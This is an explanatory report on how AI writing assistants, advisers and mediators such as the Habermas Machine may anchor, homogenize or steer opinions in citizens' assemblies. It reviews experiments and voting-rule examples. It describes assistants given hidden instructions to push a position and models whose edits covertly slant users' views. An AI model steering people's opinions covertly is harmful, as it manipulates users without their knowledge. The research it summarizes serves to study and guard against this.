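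These figures don't show exactly how large the effect would be in an assembly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 ways to set up a test of anchoring in language models, which differ in details such as how far away the anchor is and whether the question mentions it directly or in passing. It does this to show that such choices can lead to different conclusions. Experiments on people involve many of the same choices.

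### From suggested words to changed opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggested wording can change what people think. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the rest used an editor in which the language model GPT-3 offered a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good or, for another group, that it is bad. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it than those who wrote unaided, and more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

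Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, committing to their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. In the second, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 wrote the suggestions.

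In both experiments, people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position. In the first, they ended up nearly half a point closer to it than the control group on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's range. GPT-4o produced a shift of roughly the same proportion in the nine-minute persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The topics and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but completing people's sentences may influence them about as much as openly arguing with them.

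The first experiment also included a group that read the AI's arguments as a static list before writing. Their opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with the assistant, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to shift their opinions, but people who reject every suggestion are not a random sample and may have differed from the control group from the start.

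Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied it had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. With 1,097 people split among at least four conditions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, this study gives organizers no evidence that adding the line "AI suggestions may be biased" to the screen will protect anyone.

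Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from their own text, much as a stranger would. Or the suggested arguments may simply be the first to come to mind when they answer the survey. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the difference would matter in an assembly. If the third is right, hearing other arguments later in the day should undo much of the shift. If one of the others is right, hearing other arguments may help less, because members still have a text they regard as their own.

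### What happens between the suggestion and the final text

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people get from the first suggestion to a finished text. They had 19 people in the US and the UK write about social media with an opinionated assistant. Straight afterwards, they replayed each person's session, pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 in which people had written without AI.

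People normally begin to write by searching their memory for something to say. Writers said in the interviews that the assistant often interrupted this search, because a suggestion appeared after a second or two, before they had finished the thought. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, rather than what they thought about the subject. Many accepted a sentence as long as it didn't contradict them. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers then edited the accepted text and added examples from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this process "reactive writing".

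In the traffic-budget assembly, a member might type "The city should" and pause. The assistant suggests "reduce congestion on its main roads". The member has no objection, accepts it and writes about being stuck on the ring road every morning. Without the suggestion, the same member might have written about the crossing outside their child's school. The final text is sincere and mostly in the member's own words, but its subject came from the assistant's suggestion.

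Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Two participants disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote counterarguments, which kept them on the topic it had raised. Participants still felt in control because they could delete or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

The logs fit this account. The median participant with an assistant took 28 of 112 words from it, but writing with AI saved only about 7.5% of the time on average because people spent time reading the suggestions. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested it at least once, and still 1.65 times as high in the text people wrote themselves.

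Those ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued what people had already written, so someone who started on loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. These differences are good evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about.

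### Judging first and seeing the advice second

Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before using AI. Several recent experiments have tested whether precautions like this work.

The most favourable result comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. They all read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. One group recorded its choice before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. An expert panel had chosen the best answers, and half of the recommendations contained a deliberate but plausible error.

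| | Own judgment first | AI recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: final answer correct | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Good advice: final answer correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation did about as well with misleading advice as the group without AI. They also seemed to lose little by judging first when the advice was good, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real loss. Someone who has committed to an answer may anchor on it and reject a better one. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the two groups' procedures differed in more than the order. For example, only the group that saw the recommendation first received a prompt to reread the scenario before giving a final answer.

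Whether people start thinking before or after they consult AI affects their ideas as well as their answers. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments in support of a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the beginning, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who started alone produced more ideas, and their ideas shared fewer words with the model's. They also spent longer on the task, about 12 minutes compared with under 10, which may account for part of the difference.

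People who make their own judgment before seeing advice are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI system's estimate. On average, their final answers were about halfway between their earlier estimates and the AI's. They gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, which could be a problem for assemblies because they often do their drafting on the last afternoon.

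How the AI responds to a person's first judgment also matters. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. For some pairs, they saw the AI's verdict from the start. For others, they decided alone and saw the verdict only if it contradicted theirs. People accepted wrong advice less often under the second arrangement, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and they got no warning when they and the AI made the same mistake. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 80 people could choose whether to ask for the AI's verdict. They asked in about a quarter of cases, usually followed the verdict and did no better overall.

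The evidence supports forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice more as protection against bad advice than as a way to reach better decisions in general. In an assembly, it is unclear what would count as bad advice, since no answer key exists for the right share of a traffic budget. Judging first may also help members start from many different figures instead of all starting from the AI's, which gives them something to disagree about when they meet.

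### Would the effect survive in an assembly?

Anchoring could be weaker in an assembly than in the writing experiments, partly because the researchers planted the bias. Jakesch and colleagues had to repeat the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence; otherwise, the model tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side. An ordinary assistant would go along with users more easily, and Bhat and colleagues warn that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant being opinionated.

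An assistant can be biased even if nobody planted the bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested models told to improve people's posts without changing the meaning. Their edits still shifted the opinions in the posts somewhat, in a predictable direction on each topic. The opinion a model gave when asked predicted that direction only moderately well (r = 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match). On atheism, the models gave a favourable opinion when asked but tended to make posts less favourable. An organizer who wants to know how a drafting tool will slant members' text would therefore have to test it on drafts. The study measured the opinions in the posts, so it doesn't show that such a tool would change what members believe.

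The participants in the writing experiments also worked alone and briefly. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people with an assistant spent about four minutes on their essays. They had no briefing and did not expect to defend the text to anyone. Assembly members have days, and other people can ask where a number came from or object to a sentence.

Discussion corrects a slanted starting point more reliably when some participants started from a different one. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman gave people decision problems that described identical outcomes in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. People who answered alone made different choices depending on the wording. The effect largely disappeared when they also saw the opposite wording, or when they talked in a small group with others who had seen it. Discussion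 was less reliable in groups where everyone had seen the same version.

An assembly with a single AI adviser could resemble those uniform groups. If everyone at a table asks about cycling and is told 10%, nobody has a competing number, and their agreement may even look like confirmation. If the adviser told half the table 10% and the other half 30%, the members would quickly discover that the figure was open to question. Giving everyone the same answer removes a disagreement that might have exposed the anchor, even though it seems fairer.

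Druckman's result may also be too optimistic for policy questions. Lives saved and lives lost describe the same outcome, and anyone who sees both can work that out. Minutes lost in traffic and injuries at crossings are different concerns, so someone who sees both must still decide which matters more. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, a 2007 article by Dennis Chong and Druckman, examined competing frames of this kind on two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. A weak frame from an AI adviser may therefore fail even if every table hears it, while a strong one could keep its influence through a fair debate.

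Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren apply the problem to lay deliberative bodies in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014). They think an assembly can't do without framing, because people need some frame to make sense of an issue, but they worry about a frame so dominant that members can't see past it. They argue that assemblies can prevent this better than ordinary public debate can, because organizers can recruit people who see the issue differently, present competing frames in the learning phase and have facilitators point out the frames. They argue for what good design could achieve, but report no experiment showing that it works.

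Inviting people to disagree may not be enough to move them beyond the AI adviser's frame. Suppose the adviser has described the traffic budget as a question of congestion. One member might object that wider roads will only attract more cars, which is a good counterargument but keeps the debate on congestion. Another might introduce a different frame by asking why the city is measuring delays instead of injuries. The first kind of objection is probably easier to think of, because the adviser's answer already contains the claim to dispute.

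Members of the French climate convention dropped the carbon tax, a specific proposal, but they mostly worked within the organizers' focus on energy demand until the end.

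## Whether AI makes a group's views more alike

If everyone at a table gets the same suggestion from an AI adviser, their opinions may move closer together. But opinions can also converge without AI, as the Queensland jurors' did, and nobody objects if members have convinced each other. A narrower range of opinion therefore does not by itself show that the adviser did harm.

### Agreement, lost variety and common shifts

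In the traffic-budget assembly, three different changes could look like views growing alike.

Members may agree because an argument persuaded them. For example, someone points out that a bus lane can carry more people than a car lane, others check the figures with an engineer, and several opponents change their minds and can all say what convinced them.

The views expressed in an assembly may become more alike even if nobody changes their mind. If a retired driver, a courier and a wheelchair user all hand in an AI-drafted paragraph about "vulnerable road users", their opinions haven't changed, but the wheelchair user's point about kerb height is missing, so the other tables never hear it.

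Many assemblies may also shift in the same direction. If thirty cities use the same model and each gives cycling a few percentage points more than it otherwise would have, members of each assembly may still disagree widely.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, treat homogenization as a fall in the variance of a group's opinions and distinguish two ways in which discussion changes opinions. People who want approval and avoid conflict tend to drift towards each other, whatever the arguments are. People who weigh the arguments may also converge, but there is no general reason why they should. Variance can fall in either case, so a fall doesn't show which process caused it. Variance can also stay the same while opinions change a lot, for example if two opponents persuade each other and swap sides. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of human deliberation, links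 opinion change to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns.

### A simple model of shared influence

Suppose the adviser's answers amount to a position *m*, and each member moves a fraction *w* of the way from their own opinion towards it:

new opinion = (1 − *w*) × old opinion + *w* × *m*

Four members rate their support for more spending on cycling at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. The adviser's position is 7, and *w* is 0.2. The members move to 3.0, 4.6, 6.2 and 7.8. Their mean rises from 5 to 5.4, and the standard deviation falls by a fifth, from 2.24 to 1.79.

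The mean moves by *w* times its distance from the adviser's position, here 0.2 × 2. The standard deviation shrinks by the fraction *w* whatever the adviser's position. An adviser at 5, the members' average, would leave the mean unchanged but still reduce the spread by a fifth. An organizer who checked only whether the adviser leaned to one side would miss this reduction.

The result depends on everyone hearing the same position and following it to the same extent. If the member at 2 distrusts the adviser and ignores it, the standard deviation falls by only 4%. The spread can grow if the adviser flatters people. For example, if it pulls the two sceptics towards 0 and the two supporters towards 10, they end up at 1.6, 3.2, 6.8 and 8.4, and the standard deviation rises by more than a fifth. Something like this might explain why the spread of opinion widened after the individual chats in DeliberationBench.

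The model leaves out what members say to each other afterwards. It does distinguish between how similar the advice is across members and how much people follow it. The two are easy to confuse, and most experiments on homogenization measure only one of them.

### Ten assemblies that share an adviser

The same arithmetic works for whole assemblies if each assembly's average replaces a member's opinion. Discussion within an assembly can cancel out members' individual mistakes, but it is less likely to remove a mistake they all got from the adviser.

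This matters to a government that reads ten assemblies' reports and takes their agreement as strong evidence. Suppose each assembly estimates what a kilometre of bus lane costs and is typically off by €1 million. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average of the ten estimates is typically off by only €0.32 million. If the errors are correlated, fewer cancel out. For *n* assemblies whose errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, the number of independent assemblies that would be equally informative is:

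effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten assemblies with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7, independent assemblies, and their average is typically off by €0.61 million. Adding more hardly helps, because thirty would count as 3.1 and no number could count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Assemblies without AI share errors too, because their members follow the same news and their organizers may invite the same well-known experts. If the correlation without AI were 0.1, ten assemblies would count as 5.3, so the adviser would account only for the drop from 5.3 to 2.7, not the full drop from ten.

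An adviser could also make up for the correlation by being accurate. If it halved each assembly's typical error to €0.5 million, the average of ten would be off by €0.30 million even with a correlation of 0.3, slightly better than ten independent assemblies without the adviser. The case against sharing an adviser is therefore weaker for costs and other checkable facts than for value judgments, such as how much speed is worth how much safety, which have no correct answer. An "error" in a value judgment would have to mean something like the distance from what Luskin and colleagues call "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones people would hold after unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so nobody could check whether the adviser had brought an assembly closer to them.

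### Different people, similar paragraphs

The strongest evidence that AI reduces variety comes from research on writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 1,501 British adults three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, people rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph for them, working from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then to choose between it and their own. Another 10,017 people, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes.

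People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred it to what they had written themselves. When the researchers asked why, people said in just over half of their answers that it reflected their opinion better.

Readers formed a different impression of the same writers when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. On 100-point scales, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. They also seemed better educated and richer, and they seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes.

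People can look more extreme and more alike at the same time. For example, a supporter and an opponent of a congestion charge can each sound surer of their side while the differences in their tone, confidence and apparent background fade.

For example, the standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell by about 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem unsure gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. The simple model predicts this pattern if the AI pulls everybody towards the same high level of confidence. Part of the difference in gains may be chance, since a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would probably have scored better with new ones, but that would not explain why the overall spread narrowed.

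Signs of doubt and anger are useful in an assembly. A hesitant paragraph shows the other members that its writer might be open to persuasion, and an angry one shows that something has gone badly wrong for somebody. If members submit their views through an AI adviser, a facilitator may see thirty calm, confident paragraphs and miss the doubt and anger behind them.

Giving the model more of the text reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Across the attributes that readers rated on 100-point scales, the distortion averaged 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the reasons. It averaged 6.0 when the researchers asked the model to improve a full paragraph and 4.8 when they asked it to rewrite one.

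To correct the problem, the researchers showed some of another 669 writers a pop-up warning about such distortions, which people had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the model to preserve the writer's position, but this did not significantly reduce the apparent extremity either. Having the model write several drafts and automatically picking the one expected to seem closest to the writer's own position cut the added extremity by 55%. But people then preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the correction. A developer competing for users would therefore have less reason to build such a system, though a public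 body could still insist on one.

In two more experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more with real money and found their paragraphs more persuasive. Both effects were larger when the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot. When that impression had changed little, the paragraphs were no more persuasive than people's own. A member who writes without help might therefore lose influence to one who uses the adviser.

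Röttger and colleagues measured what strangers inferred from a paragraph, not whether the writers' opinions changed. Members who meet in person can hear each other's voices and ask what someone meant, so the loss of variety would matter more where people know each other's views only in writing, as when an AI system summarizes hundreds of statements.

### How varied the advice is

An AI adviser is more likely to make a group's views alike if its own answers vary little. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of AI agents with human assemblies on the same questions. No humans took part in the AI groups, so the results describe the AI agents themselves but don't measure how their advice affects the people who receive it.

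Each AI group had five agents, which filled in a survey before and after discussing a topic over two rounds. Flechtner ran 1,980 trials, a third of them with the surveys but no discussion. The trials covered twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies and eleven model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For comparison, he used survey answers from 407 members of the real assemblies.

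He measured diversity by the average distance between pairs of participants:

mean pairwise distance = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

The four members who rated cycling at 2, 4, 6 and 8 form six pairs, whose ratings differ by 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2. The mean pairwise distance is 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3. After the adviser pulls the ratings towards 7, the mean distance falls to about 2.7. In a survey with many questions, the distance between two people is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each question. Flechtner also put all the questions on a common scale first.

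Before discussion, the average distance was 18.8 in the human assemblies and about 6.5 in the AI groups. Discussion reduced it to 17.6 in the human assemblies but raised it slightly in the AI groups, to between 6.8 and 6.9. The human assemblies therefore lost about 6% of their diversity without any AI, a useful baseline for judging an AI adviser.

Part of the difference between humans and AI comes from the experiment's design. Most AI groups were five copies of one model, with the random variation in its output set to zero. Groups that mixed models from different developers are a fairer comparison, and they started at about 9.5, which is still only half the human figure.

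Variety alone doesn't show that a group has reasoned well, so Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "safety matters more than speed", and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate and how strongly their policy rankings correlate. The gap between the two correlations shows how inconsistent the pair is:

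Deliberative Reason Index = 1 − 2 × average gap across all pairs

Suppose a driver's and a cyclist's views have a correlation of −0.6 on the considerations and −0.6 on the policies. Their gap is 0 because the two correlations are the same, even though they disagree about both. Two other members rank the policies very similarly (0.8), but their views on the considerations are unrelated (0). Their gap is 0.8, although they would vote the same way. The index therefore measures shared understanding of the issue, not agreement itself. This makes it a better test than variance of whether people have reached agreement through argument, although it can't show which argument led to it.

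The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies, but by only about 0.029 in AI groups that Flechtner had instructed in the norms of good deliberation, and this gain was statistically fragile. The agents did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. On ethically contested topics, such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, the index fell. Yet the AI discussions scored about as highly as human ones on an automatic measure of respect, justification and engagement (2.94 and 2.98 out of 4), so an organizer who read only the transcripts could easily miss the difference in the index.

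Flechtner also gave agents different personas, based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. In this small pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, the average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Developers can therefore make AI output varied. This might be enough for an adviser, since the humans would do the deliberating, but it would not make a group of agents a good substitute for an assembly.

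### Simulated agreement

Some organizers may want to simulate an assembly before paying for a real one. Shao (2026) tested how closely AI agents reproduce the outcomes of real groups in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. The human groups had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 of these groups and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

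Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of their AI versions in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a different way of accounting for silent members gave almost the same gaps.

Much of this agreement arose without argument. In reasoning mode, the agents were unanimous in 91% of groups even when they couldn't read each other's messages. Agreement also didn't indicate accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, the reasoning agents agreed in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

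Shao also replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question without a correct answer. Here the simulation erred in the opposite direction, with the agents keeping their assigned opinions more than the students had kept theirs. This second test involved only five groups and 20 people, so it can't establish a pattern, but it fits Flechtner's finding that AI groups moved slightly apart on policy questions where humans converged. A city that simulated its traffic-budget assembly could not safely assume that the simulation exaggerates agreement on every item. Like Flechtner's experiment, the replay shows how agents behave among themselves, not how people change when they consult one.

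### Groups of people and AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put humans and AI agents together in groups of 24. Everyone in a group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired members at random. Each partner wrote a sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The humans earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not which partners were.

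| AI agents | Humans | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, a moderate number to hinder agreement, and a large majority to restore it. The groups with 3 and 18 agents ended up about equally united, but on different kinds of description. Groups with 3 agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 18 settled on "triangle" and "square". When the researchers asked afterwards, the humans in the 18-agent groups agreed less with the final description.

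The samples are too small to support the pattern on their own. The experiment included 127 people, but each row of the table describes a single group, and the last group had only six humans. Chance events in the early rounds can decide which description catches on, so a second group with the same mix might have turned out differently. By comparison, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared 391 discussion groups. The result also depended on the model, as similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 when Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with a weaker version of the same model.

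Naming a shape is also very different from dividing a traffic budget. Nobody loses anything if a figure is called a triangle instead of a rabbit, and the researchers paid people to match their partners. Players couldn't give reasons or object. Assembly members have interests to defend, and a single AI adviser would not normally take part as one participant among many. An outside check would probably be weak in an assembly too, because someone who saw only that the members agreed could not tell whose description they had adopted.

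### Evidence that AI can add variety

AI agents that make similar comments do not always make people's contributions more similar. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) simulated Reddit discussions and found that comments by ordinary AI agents were much more similar to each other than human comments were (0.54 compared with 0.23, where a higher number means more similar content). They then had 221 students discuss topics online for four days in nine threads, some with AI agents and some without. The students covered a wider range of ideas when AI agents took part. The average similarity among their own contributions was 0.30 to 0.31 in the threads with AI, compared with 0.40 in those without it.

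One possible reason is that the agents replied to people. Without AI, 63% of students got no reply, compared with 27% when ordinary agents took part and 21% when the agents had personas. The ordinary agents often asked questions, which may have drawn out points that students wouldn't otherwise have made. But students in a thread read and answer each other, so their contributions aren't independent. As with the ten assemblies, this reduces the effective sample, which is probably closer to nine threads than to 221 students. The experiment is good evidence that AI doesn't necessarily narrow a discussion, but weaker evidence that it would reliably widen one.

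AI can also affect whom people talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had 711 Americans discuss a divisive topic in small chat rooms, in 80 sessions of four rounds. After each round, people could move to another room. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own position and was instructed to reinforce it, even if it was divisive. In others, its suggestions also took into account the positions of others in the room, and it was instructed to acknowledge their points and find common ground.

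The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room. It fell by an average of 0.135 when the suggestions took others into account, a significant improvement over sessions without AI (p = 0.004). It did not change significantly when the suggestions were based only on the participant's own position, though the rooms' average opinions moved further apart. Segregation stayed about the same in a supplementary experiment where people saw written advice to acknowledge others and look for common ground but got no suggested messages.

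Only 6.4% of participants changed their position at any point, so the AI hardly affected the range of opinion among them. It did change who talked with whom. Most assemblies would gain little from this, because organizers can seat people with different views together themselves. The effect of the instructions is more useful to them. The same model helped people with different views stay together under one prompt but not under the other. Participants' wording may still have become more alike under both prompts. AI wrote 37% of the messages in the sessions with the more considerate suggestions and 45% in the others, and people sent nearly all of the suggestions they used without changing them. Huq and colleagues analysed the tone and number of messages, which would not show whether people's reasons had grown more alike.

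*Enhancing structured democratic dialogues* (Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside, 2026) has the setting closest to a real deliberation but offers the least evidence on variety. It tested an AI assistant in an online dialogue about protecting humanity from the risks of AI. Twelve participants, who were experts rather than ordinary citizens, each received a version of one of their ideas that ChatGPT-4 had rewritten to be more specific, measurable, assignable, relevant and tied to a deadline. Seven thought the rewriting had improved their text by a lot or more. The researchers did not measure whether the ideas became more alike, but putting them all into the same five-part template might well have made them more similar in form, whatever it did to their content.

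Laouris and colleagues warn that participants who share a model may all be subject to its biases, and suggest that each person could use their own. Flechtner's mixed groups give a rough idea of how much this might help. They were clearly more varied (a distance of 9.5) than the single-model groups (6.5), but far less varied than the human assemblies (18.8). Giving members different models would probably make the advice more varied, though not as varied as the members' own views.

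## How AI mediators write a group's common statement

An assembly usually has to submit a single text, even when its members disagree. At the French climate convention, facilitators and legal advisers did much of the drafting. An AI mediator can draft a common text in seconds, but it also determines which wordings the members can vote on.

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, an article in *Science*. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work shaped the theory of deliberative democracy. Much of the later research on AI mediators builds on the article or criticizes it.

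### From private opinions to a final choice

The system combines two language models, both trained from Chinchilla, an older and fairly small DeepMind model. The generative model writes draft statements. The reward model uses what a member has written to predict how much that member would agree with a draft.

1. Members write down their opinions. Each privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other.
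2. The generative model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
3. The reward model estimates how much each member would agree with each draft. This gives a predicted ranking of the drafts for every member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps one draft, as if the members had held an election. The system goes through steps 2 to 4 four times and ends up with four finalists.
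5. The members rank the four finalists themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The generative model writes new drafts from the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. Another simulated election and another real vote follow.
8. Members compare the first winner with the revised one and say which they prefer.

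The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Based on figures in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system writes 64 drafts before the members' first vote and shows the members four of them.

The developers trained both models on feedback from 2,110 earlier participants from a British online research platform. They also tested which parts of the system mattered most. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups liked. Much of the system's success therefore comes from predictions about the drafts, and members see neither the predictions nor most of the drafts.

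### How the drafts and the voting rule decide the winner

Suppose five members of the traffic-budget assembly use such a system, and it has three drafts to choose from:

- **Roads:** "We believe the city should widen its main roads first, because delays affect everyone."
- **Cycling:** "We believe the city should build cycle lanes first, because many people are afraid to ride."
- **Junctions:** "We believe the city should rebuild its most dangerous junctions first, because this helps people however they travel."

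Three members are drivers, who rank Roads first, Junctions second and Cycling last. The other two are cyclists, who rank the options in the reverse order.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If no draft does, the method compares chains of pairwise victories. Roads beats both Junctions and Cycling by three to two, so it wins, even though two of the five members rank it last and nobody ranks Junctions last.

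Chooi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong kind of rule for finding common ground, because it lets a slight majority override everybody else. They prefer the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Under it, a coalition of members can block a draft if there are enough other drafts that they all like better:

share of drafts the coalition prefers > 1 − coalition's share of the members

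The two cyclists make up 40% of the group, so they can block a draft only if they agree that more than 60% of the drafts are better. They prefer two of the three drafts (67%) to Roads, so they can block it. The three drivers make up 60% of the group, so they need to agree on more than 40%. They prefer two of the three drafts to Cycling, so they can block it. Nobody can block Junctions, because each side prefers only one draft (33%) to it.

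| Drafts in the election | Winner under the Schulze method | Draft that nobody can block |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, Cycling, Junctions | Roads | Junctions |
| Roads, Cycling | Roads | Roads |
| Cycling, Junctions | Junctions | Junctions |

The outcome depends as much on which statements the generative model drafts as on the rule for choosing among them. If the model never writes Junctions, the cyclists can't block Roads even under the veto rule. If it never writes Roads, Junctions wins under both rules.

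A wrong prediction can also change the result. Suppose one driver writes a hesitant paragraph, and the reward model wrongly predicts that this driver would put Junctions first and Roads second. Junctions then beats both other drafts by three to two. This mistake favours a compromise, but others might not. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may misread some people more often, such as those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views in writing.

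The Schulze method has the advantage that it is designed so that adding exact copies of a draft does not change the outcome, and a model that writes ten versions of Roads does not give the drivers ten times the influence. Chooi and colleagues point out a drawback. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins if a slight majority likes it best. Under the veto rule, a minority of just 2% could block that statement, because they would prefer the other 99% of the drafts to it, and a group that size needs to prefer only more than 98%.

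But the veto rule counts each copy of a statement separately, so its protection depends on what the model tends to write. If most of the drafts are versions of Roads, the drivers can block other statements more easily. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the mix of drafts acceptable. They also show that a good sample can require many drafts and votes. They allow a small tolerance in the blocking threshold, and prove that halving it roughly quadruples the number of both needed in the worst case.

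Their experiments used opinions that ChatGPT generated for invented people, so it is unclear how often real groups would get a statement that a sizeable minority could have blocked. A city could also decide that majority rule is fair. It should then present the result as the majority's position, since calling it "common ground" would suggest that the cyclists agreed.

### What the experiments found

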